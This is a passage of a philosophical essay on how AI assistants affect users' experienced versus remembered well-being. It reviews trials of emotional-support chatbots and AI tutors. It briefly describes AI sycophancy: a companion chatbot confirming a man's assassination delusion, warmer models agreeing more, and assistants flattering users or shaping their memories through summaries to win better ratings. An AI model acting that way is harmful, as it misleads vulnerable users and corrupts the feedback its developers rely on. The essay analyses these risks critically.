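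"Hindsight" can also mean something as immediate as the user's next message, as in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026). Suppose the tutor gives a full solution and the student replies, "I only wanted a hint." The method shows the model this reply and recalculates how likely each word of its original solution would have been with the reply included. Training then makes the model less likely to produce the words whose probability fell. After training on 14,000 real conversations, the model Qwen3-8B improved on every reported benchmark, including tests of following instructions.

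The user's next message is easy to collect and can correct misunderstandings, but it arrives before the exam or the former partner's reply. If the woman thanks the assistant for blaming her partner, the method will probably encourage more such responses. If she closes the conversation, the method gets no feedback on the last response.

### Helping to write the memory

An assistant that talks to someone for weeks can affect the memory that a delayed rating depends on. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, argues that people work out their stories about themselves partly in conversation. Osler's sister, for example, would accept her description of herself as a bossy older sister but would question a claim to be a quiet one. Chatbots now take part too. If someone describes an awkward conversation at work and the chatbot replies that she was brave, it offers an interpretation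 she might not have reached alone.

Osler worries that people may give chatbots too much authority over these stories. She draws on Eleanor Byrne's idea of narrative deference, in which a person lets someone else decide how to describe an experience central to their life story. Chatbots may invite such deference because they respond like another person but seem as impartial as a machine.

Users can also have too much control. By choosing what to mention, someone can get an agreeable chatbot to confirm almost any story, and the confirmation feels like a second opinion. In an extreme case that Osler describes, a man who believed he was a trained assassin was arrested in 2021 for trying to break into Windsor Castle and kill Queen Elizabeth II. His companion chatbot had reassured him of his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed him with psychosis.

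Software can shape memories without any conversation. Osler mentions phone apps that set a family's Christmas photographs to sentimental music. The resulting slideshow suggests a loving family and leaves out whatever nobody photographed. She also borrows an example from Robert Clowes about a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on an app to remember his favourite places in New York. An update replaces them with popular tourist sites, and he can't notice the change because he has no independent memory of the originals.

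Suppose the woman talks to the assistant every night for a month, and it keeps a summary of what she has been through. The summary says that her partner never deserved her and that she began to recover during her first conversation with the assistant. When the company asks her to rate that conversation, she will judge it partly through the assistant's account. If flattering summaries tend to come before high delayed ratings, training on those ratings will make such summaries more common, even if nobody planned it. The safeguard in hindsight simulation doesn't apply here, because it depends on keeping the assistant's words away from whatever determines the outcome, and those words have already affected the memory that helps determine her rating.

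Records can also make memory more accurate. Osler cites Anna Bortolan's suggestion that digital records can support people when depression distorts how they see themselves. Someone in a depressive episode might look at a mood diary and see that earlier episodes had passed. But Osler adds that a detailed record of years of depression could make it harder for someone to start thinking of themselves as happy. An accurate summary of the woman's month might remind her that she has recovered from bad nights before, or keep her thinking about the breakup.

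Osler's argument is philosophical, and she doesn't measure how often chatbots change what people remember. A company could begin to measure this by giving a random half of its users summaries of their conversations and later asking all users to rate those conversations. If the summaries raised the ratings, the company could check what each group remembered against the transcripts. If the users who got summaries also remembered less accurately, that would be a reason not to train on the higher ratings.

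## Emotional support conversations

A company can learn within minutes whether people like an assistant that comforts them, but it has to follow them for weeks to find out whether the assistant helps them. Several recent experiments have done this with people who talked to chatbots about their feelings. None set out to compare the experiencing self with the remembering self, so what we can learn about either from the results depends heavily on what the researchers asked people and when.

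### Four weeks with warm and cold models

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, and asked them to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers varied its warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it wrote. Adding the vector made the model joke, describe feelings and experiences of its own, and show an interest in getting to know the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The five settings ran from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with the ordinary model at 0. The researchers used a steering vector instead of written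 instructions, though instructions would have been simpler, because users can talk a model out of its instructions. The vector held up much better when simulated users tried.

The researchers also randomly assigned about half the participants to discuss personal topics such as health, careers and relationships, and the rest to debate British government policy. In a third random assignment, they gave half the participants a model with memory of earlier conversations. The memory had no detectable effect on how much participants liked the model or on their health.

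People who discussed personal topics rated their mood before and after each conversation. Those who talked to a warm model felt better afterward than those who talked to a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100 after adjusting for their mood beforehand. This benefit faded over the month, as mood after talking to a warm model fell by about 0.12 points per session, or a little over 2 points in all. Mood after talking to a cold model fell about a third as fast, and that decline could have been due to chance.

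After every conversation, on either kind of topic, participants also rated the model. In the first session they found warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because warm models had become less engaging and cold ones more so. Participants found the moderately warm setting of +0.5 more appealing than the warmest. Warm models had no detectable advantage in helpfulness, even at the start.

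Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact, which the researchers combined into separate scores for emotional and social health. Warmth had no detectable effect on either score. For emotional health, the estimated difference between warm and cold models was zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out all but a very small effect.

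People who discussed personal topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 48 percent of the first group would score above the second group's average, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The people who discussed personal topics also rated their conversations about 4 points less helpful.

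That result doesn't show whether people were worse off than they would have been without the personal conversations. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with another 1,506 people, who had a single conversation and answered the questionnaires about a month later. People who had debated policy all month were in slightly better emotional health than the single-conversation group (0.09 standard deviations), while people who had discussed personal topics were about the same. The researchers suggest that daily emotional conversations may replace something more beneficial without doing direct harm. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, and people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from those who don't.

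Warm models also increased people's attachment, including their sadness when each week's conversations ended and their interest in having an AI companion in future.

### Comparisons with no chatbot

Kirk and colleagues mainly compared one kind of chatbot with another. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a journal. 334 people had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot about topics such as gratitude, guilt and depression, while 193 people spent about a minute writing about each of the same twelve topics. After each topic, everyone answered the question "How happy are you right now?"

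For nine of the twelve topics, people were happier after talking to the chatbot than after writing, and the difference was greatest for the most painful topics. The chatbot's tone tended to follow the user's but was more positive in 90 percent of cases. On painful topics, users' own messages also became more positive as the conversation went on.

Some of the difference may be due to time, since people who chatted for five minutes had longer to move on from their guilt than people who had just spent a minute writing about it. The first messages to the chatbot matched the journal entries in length and tone, which suggests that the two groups began in a similar state but doesn't rule out an effect of the extra minutes.

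Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, tested a chatbot called overit in a situation closer to that of the woman who writes to an assistant after her breakup. As well as sympathising, overit asks what happened and looks for a belief that may be keeping the person distressed, such as "I'm not good enough". It then goes through the evidence for and against the belief and asks the person to consider another explanation. The researchers randomly assigned 254 adults in the United States and Britain to one session of about 20 minutes or to surveys alone.

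Average scores on a questionnaire about breakup distress, where higher is worse, changed as follows:

| Group | At the start | After 7 days | After about 36 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 35.3 | 26.6 | 26.0 |
| Surveys only | 36.0 | 32.2 | 29.0 |

The one-month follow-up was exploratory, and about a third of the participants had dropped out by the seventh day. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that the other group was making anyway. A hedonist would still call that a benefit, even if both groups later reached the same level of distress. If the gap narrowed steadily between the two follow-ups, the chatbot group averaged about four points less distress over those four weeks.

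The trial doesn't show that challenging people's beliefs was what helped. The other group had no conversation, so a chatbot that only listened might have done as well. People in the chatbot group also saw a "breakup recovery score", which could have affected their later answers. The breakups were, on average, almost 18 months old, and nearly a third of the participants were already in a new relationship, so the results are weak evidence of what helps a few hours after a breakup.

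Benefits can also build up over several weeks. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use a well-being app called Flourish or to wait for access. The app's chatbot talks to students about how they feel and suggests activities, such as paying someone a compliment or going for a walk. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others (by about a third of a standard deviation), less loneliness and a stronger sense of belonging. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it. The students on the waiting list had nothing comparable to do, so some of the benefit may have come from taking part in something that was supposed to help.

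These results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues, because an app can be better than no app even if making its chatbot warmer adds nothing. The Flourish chatbot also sends students to other people, and Cachia and colleagues suspect this helps explain why the students felt less lonely.

There is little evidence about longer periods. According to *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 32 randomized trials of AI emotional support found significant short-term effects on symptoms of depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effects. Most of the trials followed people for no more than eight weeks, so the lack of a significant long-term effect is only weak evidence that the benefits disappear. The paper also mentions a second meta-analysis, in which chatbots reduced symptoms without significantly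 improving overall well-being, the opposite of the pattern among the students who used Flourish.

The gap may exist partly because developers have mostly tried to provide relief. *Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 91 papers on emotional support chatbots and related systems. Of the 60 that built or evaluated a system, 57 aimed at relief, and none of the 91 followed users over time or measured whether they had become better at coping. The review classified papers from their titles and abstracts, so it could have missed a follow-up reported only in the full text. Still, the sample suggests that the field has mainly tried to make people feel better soon, which isn't the same as serving the experiencing self, because that self also has to live through the following weeks.

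### Whom people would confide in next time

An assistant can also change whom people want to talk to. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant, a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a stranger. The effect held even among people who had originally asked for a human.

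In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 32 to 43 percent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 83 to 72 percent. (They could choose both.) Neither share changed much among people assigned impersonal topics. "A human" could mean a friend in this study, so the shift wasn't just a preference for an AI over a stranger.

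These answers are about decision utility. They don't show that people were better off talking to an AI or that people later acted on what they said. In the ChatGPT study, people whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to choose an AI afterwards. This is only a correlation, but a company trying to make users return would have reason to provide more validation, whether or not it helped them.

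In the two experiments, people rated the AI as more empathetic than the stranger only if they had asked for an AI. Yet an automatic judge rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had asked for an AI. Perhaps people who got the partner they wanted felt better during the conversation, or they felt the same but judged it more generously afterward. Shi and colleagues asked for ratings only at the end, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

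### What the answers measure

The five experiments used outcomes that correspond to different senses of utility.

| Study | What people reported | When | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Mood | Just before and after each personal conversation | Instant utility at two moments |
| Kirk and colleagues | How engaging, likeable and helpful the model was | Just after each conversation | An immediate evaluation |
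| Kirk and colleagues | Depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness, social contact | Before and after the month | Mostly later feeling |
| Heffner and colleagues | Happiness "right now" | Just after each topic | Instant utility at one moment |
| Menzel and colleagues | Breakup distress | After 7 and about 36 days | Later feeling |
| Shi and colleagues | Whom they would confide in | Just after a conversation, or on day 28 | Decision utility |
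| Cachia and colleagues | Positive feelings, loneliness, flourishing | After 2, 4 and 6 weeks | Later feeling, with some judgement of life |

Even the mood measures don't fully capture total utility, because nobody recorded how people felt during the conversations. Someone who cried for twenty minutes and then calmed down could give the same answer at the end as someone who was calm throughout.

Most of the follow-up questions were about how people had been feeling, so the answers depended on memories of recent days, not of the conversation. A person who filled in the breakup questionnaire on day 36 reported how much the breakup still hurt, and could have given the same answer whether she thought the chatbot session had been wise or a waste of time.

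The lack of improvement in Kirk and colleagues' trial is therefore evidence about the experiencing self. It counts against lasting gains from warmth, but it doesn't rule out brief ones. Suppose the 2.5-point lift in mood lasted for an hour after each of 20 conversations. Those 50 point-hours, spread over the 448 waking hours in four weeks, would raise average mood by about 0.1 points out of 100. A questionnaire at the end of the month couldn't detect that increase, but it would still be a small gain in total utility.

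The same result is not evidence in favour of the remembering self. Even if warm conversations feel good for a moment and do no lasting good, people may not come to regret them. Someone could be just as lonely after a month and still be glad she had something to talk to in the evenings, while someone else could be less lonely but embarrassed about how it happened. To find out whether people regret the conversations, researchers would have to ask how they feel about them in retrospect.

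A few of the results come closer to this. The ratings of warm models are evaluations, and they fell as people gained experience, which is one reason ratings from first conversations are a poor guide for training. However, each rating was about the conversation that had just ended. At the end of the trial, participants also wrote a short reflection on the whole experience, but the main results don't include a comparison of warm and cold models based on these reflections.

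After six weeks, Cachia and colleagues asked students what using the app had been like, and 58 percent mentioned, unprompted, that their overall well-being had improved. This is a retrospective evaluation, but it has no comparison group and covers the whole app, not just the chatbot. Their flourishing questionnaire, which covers things like meaning and self-acceptance, is closer to life satisfaction, but it too is about the student's life rather than any conversation.

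The breakup trial comes closest to providing a delayed rating. Immediately after the session, people who had used the chatbot gave an average rating of 7.9 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend the app, compared with 5.8 for people who had only answered surveys in it. A week later, the chatbot was still ahead on recommendation, by 56 percent to 23 percent. This suggests that the favourable opinion wasn't just relief at the end of a painful conversation. But it isn't surprising that people would sooner recommend an app that talked to them than one that only surveyed them, and a week is a short time to find out whether a new view of a relationship was right.

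### A trial that would measure both

A better study would recruit people within a few days of a breakup and randomly assign them to two versions of the same assistant. One version would only comfort them. The other would offer the same comfort and then, once they were calmer, ask what had gone wrong. The researchers would keep the length and warmth of the conversations as similar as possible, so that only the questions differed. A third group could talk to the assistant about something else for the same length of time, to show whether either version was better than a distraction. Neither version should say that a former partner was to blame when nobody knows whether that is true.

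To measure experience, the researchers would ask participants how they felt at random moments during the conversation and over the next two weeks, with further weeks of sampling after three and six months. Prompts during a conversation about a breakup could be intrusive, so the researchers might send those prompts to only a random half of the participants and check whether they changed anything. Adding up the answers would give an estimate of total utility for the sampled periods.

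To measure evaluation, the researchers would ask participants after a week, a month and six months how the conversation had felt at the time and, separately, whether they were glad to have had it. As with the mountaineer's expedition, the two answers could differ, and one overall rating would hide the difference. A random half of the participants could reread the transcript before answering, which would show how much the evaluation depended on forgetting. Some participants would probably not remember the conversation at all, and the researchers should report how many, because the remembering self can't evaluate a conversation the person has forgotten.

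The trial would need about 400 people in each group at the final follow-up to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the versions on either measure. That is fewer than Kirk and colleagues recruited, though keeping them for six months would be harder.

If the people who were asked questions felt better over the six months and were also more glad they had the conversation, asking questions would serve both selves better. The two selves' interests would conflict only if one version led to better moods over the six months and the other led to more favourable judgements of the conversation.

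### The first hour after the breakup

Nobody has run that trial, so an assistant that hears from the woman at one in the morning has to act without its results.

At first, the theories of welfare lead to much the same advice. On the experience view, intense distress is the worst thing about her situation, and relieving it matters a great deal even if the relief lasts only until morning. The life-satisfaction view is compatible with comforting her, since hardly anyone's standards for their life require them to be questioned about their failings while they are sobbing. Velleman, too, counts a bad night as bad whatever it later leads to. *Beyond Feeling Better* cites psychological research indicating that acute or uncontrollable stress calls for validation and emotional support.

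So the assistant should begin with comfort. It could tell her that of course this hurts, that she doesn't have to understand tonight why it happened, and that it is willing to listen. It could ask whether she would like to call anyone. If anything she says suggests she might hurt herself, getting her help comes before everything else.

Then she asks whether it was all his fault. The assistant doesn't know, because it has heard only her side and she is in no state to tell it fully. It can comfort her without answering, for example by saying that what he did tonight clearly hurt her and that being this upset doesn't mean she did anything wrong. Whether it should also agree that he was entirely to blame depends on honesty as well as welfare. A hedonist could favour agreeing if it would improve her moods in the long run, while Sumner would not treat her satisfaction as authoritative about her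 welfare if the truth would destroy it.

Developers may find it hard to make an assistant that comforts people without agreeing with them. In a test of sycophancy, Kirk and colleagues' model scored 37 percent at a very cold setting and 89 percent at a very warm one, both more extreme than any setting in the trial. A company that made its assistant warmer for the woman's sake could therefore make it more likely to tell her that her partner was to blame.

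Evidence that a user felt better after a conversation doesn't show whether the assistant told them the truth. After talking to a breakup chatbot, one participant stopped blaming themselves and concluded that "I was failed by someone I trusted". Another decided that they had been sabotaging themselves. Both called these conclusions insights, and people who reported an insight tended to improve more. But the researchers measured distress and could not check whether participants' accounts of their relationships were right.

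### Whether to ask what went wrong

Once she is calmer, the assistant can leave it there or ask what she thinks went wrong. Asking doesn't have to make her uncomfortable, because some questions are comforting. In Quan and colleagues' own study, 19 people used a support chatbot for two weeks. They said they felt understood when it explored their circumstances and acknowledged their feelings, and how accurately it estimated their emotions made little difference. Asking the woman about the hardest part of the evening could help her feel less alone, while asking what part she played in the quarrel is more likely to hurt.

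Suppose the second question makes the next hour two points worse, but also helps her stop going over the same argument, so that the 20 minutes she spends brooding each day are one point less painful. She gains a third of a point-hour each day, which makes up for the bad hour after six days. If the effect lasts for a month, someone who cares only about total utility should want the assistant to ask.

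The assistant could also wait to ask the question. After she has slept, she may be able to think more clearly about her part in the quarrel, and it would probably hurt less. The breakup trial gives some support for asking eventually, but not for asking at one in the morning. However, she may never come back, and then the assistant would have missed its only chance to ask. It could offer to talk the next day about what happened and let her decide.

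If she comes back every night for three weeks and asks for the same reassurance, the theories again agree, but they no longer favour comfort alone. *Beyond Feeling Better* cites research suggesting that repeated reassurance can keep depressive rumination going. If so, each evening's relief would help make the next day worse, and she would be unlikely to look back on the three weeks with much satisfaction. The assistant would do better to help her plan something for the following day or encourage her to see a friend. Shi and colleagues' results are a reason to do this early, because people who talk to an AI about personal matters may become less inclined to turn to other people.

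The two views conflict when a painful question lowers someone's mood overall. Suppose the assistant asks the question, and the woman realises that she had stopped confiding in her partner a year before he left. She feels guilty from time to time for many months, and the realisation makes her next relationship neither better nor worse. When researchers add up her moods over the year, the total is lower than if she had never thought about it. Yet when they ask her, she says she is glad she knows. She remembers accurately how much it hurt, and she had wanted to be honest with herself long before the breakup, so neither faulty memory nor a change in her values explains her answer.

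On the experience view, the assistant should have left her alone. Its question made her year worse, and her being glad counts only as a pleasant feeling when she thinks about it. On the life-satisfaction view, the question may have done her good, if honesty with herself matters to how she judges her life and not just that one conversation. An objective list theorist could say that she gained self-knowledge, which would benefit her even if she wished she didn't have it. On Kauppinen's formula, the painful months have narrative value only if they contributed to one of her goals, so his account supports asking the question only if understanding herself was a goal worth having.

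The assistant can't know that night whether she will later be glad of the question. A developer could use delayed ratings from others in her position to estimate the chance that she will be, and mood records to estimate how many bad hours she would go through first. The developer would still have to decide how many bad hours being glad is worth.

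## Difficult tutoring that students may value later

The student's case is easier to study than the woman's because a test can show within days whether half an hour of hints taught him any algebra, whereas nobody can mark her new understanding of her breakup. But his score is relevant to the two selves only as evidence of what he may later experience or endorse, since it doesn't measure his feelings or how he judges his life.

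### Why harder practice can work better

The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow learners down or make practice uncomfortable but help them retain more. Spacing out practice is one example. A student who does ten problems on each of three days will have forgotten part of the method by the second day, so he starts slowly and makes mistakes. If he did all thirty in one evening, the last ones would go more smoothly, but he would probably remember less a month later.

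Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory instead of rereading it. When a student rereads a solution, he feels that he knows it because every line looks familiar. When he tries to write it out on a blank page, he finds he can't explain why a sign changed in the third line. Trying to recall the solution feels worse than rereading it, but it helps him remember the method better.

Students can also attempt a problem before anyone explains how to solve it, which researchers call productive failure. Many get it wrong, but they find out what they don't know and can make better use of the explanation. *DIY productive failure* reports that the method improved performance in a large undergraduate biology course. The comparison was demanding because the other students had short explanations mixed with worksheets and questions, a form of teaching the university had refined over several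 years, rather than lectures alone.

A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. If the student has never understood what a variable is, he may struggle with hints about rearranging an equation for half an hour, fail, and learn nothing. Spacing can't help with homework due tomorrow, although the assistant could offer him a similar problem later in the week.

### Feeling that you have learned

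In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues taught Harvard students the same physics in two ways. Some students heard a polished lecture, while others worked on problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The students switched formats for the next topic. They learned more in the active classes but felt that they had learned less. The researchers think this is partly because active classes take more effort, which students can mistake for a sign of poor learning.

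The students gave these opinions after the class, in retrospect, and their judgement was as misleading as any frustration they had felt during the lesson. Even a perfect memory of the lesson wouldn't have shown them how much physics they had learned. A company that trained a tutor on ratings from the end of each lesson could therefore end up with a tutor that lectures.

Other studies suggest that this mismatch is common but not inevitable. According to *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77 percent of students in lecture-based classes agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5 percent in classes with more group activity. Students in the more active classes were also slightly less likely to consider the material useful or important. This is only an association, but if hard teaching makes students care less about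 a subject, they may be less likely to approve of the teaching later, which would weaken the argument from hindsight.

By contrast, medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial in which each student experienced both kinds of teaching. The researchers suggest that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better judges of their own learning. The trial's measure of the "feeling of learning" combined enjoyment, perceived learning, the instructor's effectiveness, and whether students wanted all their courses taught this way. All four favoured the active sessions. If they had conflicted, an overall score would have hidden the difference between how a session felt and how students evaluated it.

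In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) randomly assigned tutorial groups to analyse either data from an experiment the students had just taken part in or ready-made data. Students who analysed data from their own experiment knew more and felt more confident, but did not give better evaluations. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

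### Answers and hints from a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) tested a choice much like the student's, between an answer and a hint, with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised it and then took an exam on similar problems without any help. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes. Others also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor based on the same model, instructed to give hints and never the full solution.

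The tutor also had the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, which teachers had written for each problem. It would ask a pupil to show his work before helping, begin with as little information as possible and add more if he remained stuck. The average scores, after adjusting for pupils' earlier grades and other differences, were roughly as follows:

| How pupils practised | Practice score | Exam score without help |
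|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did much better in practice than pupils without AI, but about 17 percent worse in the exam. The tutor more than doubled practice scores and largely prevented the drop in exam scores, but its pupils did no better in the exam than those who had only their books. The trial is good evidence against giving pupils answers, but weaker evidence that hints from an AI teach more than ordinary homework does.

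An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that pupils were copying. Their most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" The chatbot was right only about half the time. If pupils had been studying its reasoning, its logical errors might have lowered their scores on the matching exam questions, but there was no detectable drop. A more accurate chatbot would therefore raise practice scores but might not solve the problem.

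The pupils misjudged their own learning too. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better when they hadn't. A company that relied on pupils' opinions at the end of the session would have overestimated both products. But the exam came straight after practice, so the trial doesn't show what pupils remembered weeks later or whether they were glad of the hints.

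*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI help can make people less persistent and less able to work alone. If that effect lasts, it could matter more to the student than one algebra score, because he would also give up sooner in other subjects. Microsoft's research review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) concludes that AI can impair higher-order thinking when students use it to bypass the struggle of learning a skill.

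### Learning more and enjoying it

Effective teaching doesn't have to feel bad. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with active-learning physics classes at Harvard, which are a stronger comparison than lectures. Students learned more in less time with the tutor, and felt more engaged. The tutor kept its messages to a few sentences, revealed one step at a time and encouraged students to try a problem before seeing the answer, according to KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time*.

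Those instructions resemble the ones Bastani and colleagues gave their tutor, so withholding the full solution can't explain why the Harvard tutor did so much better. The students, the subjects and the lessons all differed. A student can also be absorbed in a problem that frustrates him, so being engaged doesn't always mean feeling good. Still, the Harvard result is evidence that students don't have to dislike a lesson to learn from it.

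A more recent trial measured enjoyment, perceived learning and retained learning in the same students. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They chose at random which students could use AI. Everyone took a test immediately afterwards and another about a week later, both without AI.

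| Outcome | Without AI | Difference with access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment, from 0 to 10 | 5.22 | +0.66 |
| Self-assessed knowledge, from 0 to 10 | 4.79 | +0.02 |
| Immediate test | 56.3% | +6.7 points |
| Test a week later | 49.5% | +5.1 points |

Students with access to AI enjoyed the session more and remembered more a week later, but they didn't think they knew more. Their higher scores on the immediate test may be partly due to cheating, since they broke the test rules more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the difference.

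How students used the AI seems to have mattered. Among those who used it, about half mainly asked for explanations, while about a third had it do the work. Students who had it do the work turned in better essays than average while they had AI, but that advantage disappeared a week later when they wrote without it. Students who asked for explanations kept more of their advantage in test scores. But students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may also have been more interested in learning. Some of these estimates are also imprecise.

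Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 22 other results from 13 randomized experiments. On average, AI raised learning by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains often came from settings where AI acted as a coach, while the losses often came from those where it could do the practice for the learner.

In the largest of the new trials, AI tools improved learning without detectably changing how students felt about their courses. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes. The tools, which university teachers designed for their own courses, included practice tutors, simulated clients and coaches that asked questions instead of giving answers. The researchers randomly chose which classes would use the tools immediately and which would wait a term.

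The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Satisfaction in ordinary course evaluations was 0.11 standard deviations lower, but the interval (−0.31 to 0.10) is also consistent with no change or a slight increase. There was no detectable change in engagement, though the researchers measured it by things like attendance and homework completion, not by asking students how they felt. Because each class used a different mix of tools, the trial can't show whether making students work harder raised their scores.

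When the researchers asked students in the AI classes about the tools themselves, 16 times as many said the tools improved the course as said they made it worse. Only about 41 percent of students answered, and this survey had no comparison group. A company that asked only whether students liked its tutor would get a much more favourable impression than the course evaluations give. Among students who said what they valued, 49 percent mentioned practice and exam preparation, while 2 percent mentioned help with critical thinking, including one who liked getting hints instead of answers to homework questions.

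These trials are no reason for an assistant to treat frustration as a sign of learning. If an enjoyable explanation followed by a short attempt teaches the student as much as half an hour of miserable hints, both selves are better off with the explanation. A developer who rewarded a tutor for being difficult would be optimising another poor measure.

### An easier ending

When hard work is unavoidable, a tutor can still change how the student remembers it. In *Ending on a High Note* (2010), Bridgid Finn found that people tended to prefer a difficult vocabulary session for future study if it continued with some easier words, even though the longer session involved more work. In *Hitting a High Note on Math Tests* (2016), Finn and David Miele found a similar preference for difficult maths tests with easier problems added. These experiments most closely match the choice between lesson A and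 lesson B, which adds ten milder minutes to the hard half hour.

Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, studied the peak-end rule in a Chinese app for learning English words. In their first experiment, 32 students learned either four words or eight. The longer task took almost twice as long, but students rated it about as pleasant. Their overall ratings correlated .76 with the average of the peak and the end, and only .31 with the average of all the pages. However, the students rated the individual pages afterwards, while watching a recording of the task, so these ratings may not match how each page felt at the time.

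The second experiment changed the app's appearance without making the words any easier. Xie and Li added warmer colours and friendly cartoon graphics to the page that congratulated students on finishing, to the final check-in page, or to both. On a scale from −4 to 4, the 14 students who saw neither redesigned page rated the task 1.60 on average. The average was about 2.6 or 2.7 for students who saw one redesigned page and 2.87 for those who saw both. A company could therefore make students remember a lesson more favourably just by decorating the last few screens.

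Students who saw both new pages also recalled 96 percent of the eight words, compared with 88 percent for those who saw neither, a difference of about two-thirds of a word. The decorated pages came after the students had studied the words, so they probably did not help anyone learn them. They might have improved students' mood for the test, or the difference might be due to chance. Nobody tested the students again later.

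An easier ending can still be good for the student if it makes him willing to come back. Suppose another lesson like A would make his evening 90 points worse but make each minute of his homework one point better, for five minutes a day over 60 days. He would end up 210 points better off than if he had done nothing. Lesson B's ten extra minutes lower his total by 10 points, so on total utility alone they are worth adding if they raise his chance of returning by about five percentage points. If he would have returned anyway, or if the next lesson would teach him nothing, the extra minutes only make his evening worse.

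The assistant may not need to lengthen the session to improve how the student remembers it. If the problems don't build on one another, the assistant can put the easier ones last. Suppose the half hour consists of 20 minutes at −4 and 10 minutes at −1. The total is −90 in either order, but the peak-end score is −4 if the hard part comes last and −2.5 if the easy part does.

The greater risk is that an easy ending misleads him about algebra. If the last three problems go well, he may think he is ready for the exam, just as the Turkish pupils overestimated what the tutor had taught them. The assistant can prevent this by telling him that the last problems were revision and that the exam will be harder. An easier ending is reasonable if he knows why it is there and it helps him review or encourages him to return for something worthwhile. If its only purpose is a better rating, the assistant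 is managing his memory of the session for the company's benefit.

### The student's half hour

Suppose the student asks for the answer and the assistant persuades him to work through hints. Even if he learns more, someone still has to explain why learning more is good for him.

The hints might make him feel better later. In the original example, lesson A had to make up 120 points compared with half an hour of copying. But an assistant that gives him the answer in seconds frees the rest of the half hour. If he would spend it with friends at +2, the hints leave him 150 points behind. Homework that feels one point better for five minutes a day would make that up in 30 days. If the exam is in three weeks and he never does algebra again, he will have regained only 105 points by then. But if his preparation also makes a two-hour exam feel one point less frightening, that adds 120 points, for a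 total gain of 225, which is more than he lost.

These figures are invented, and the real ones could easily point the other way. The trials support the claim that doing his own work can help the student solve problems later. None of them followed students' moods over the next few weeks, so they don't show that the skill makes up for the frustration. Contractor and Reyes also warn that their study held learning time almost constant, whereas many students use AI to save time. If AI lets the student learn the same amount in less time, he benefits, but if he stops studying sooner, he may learn less.

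He might instead feel no better over the following month but remember in June how stuck he was and be proud that he solved the problem himself. Someone who gives weight to people's evaluations can count this in favour of the hints even if the student's total utility is lower. The student's approval carries more weight if he knows how the exam went and is judging by standards he already had. None of the trials asked students months later whether they were glad that a tutor had held back the answer, so they don't show how often this happens.

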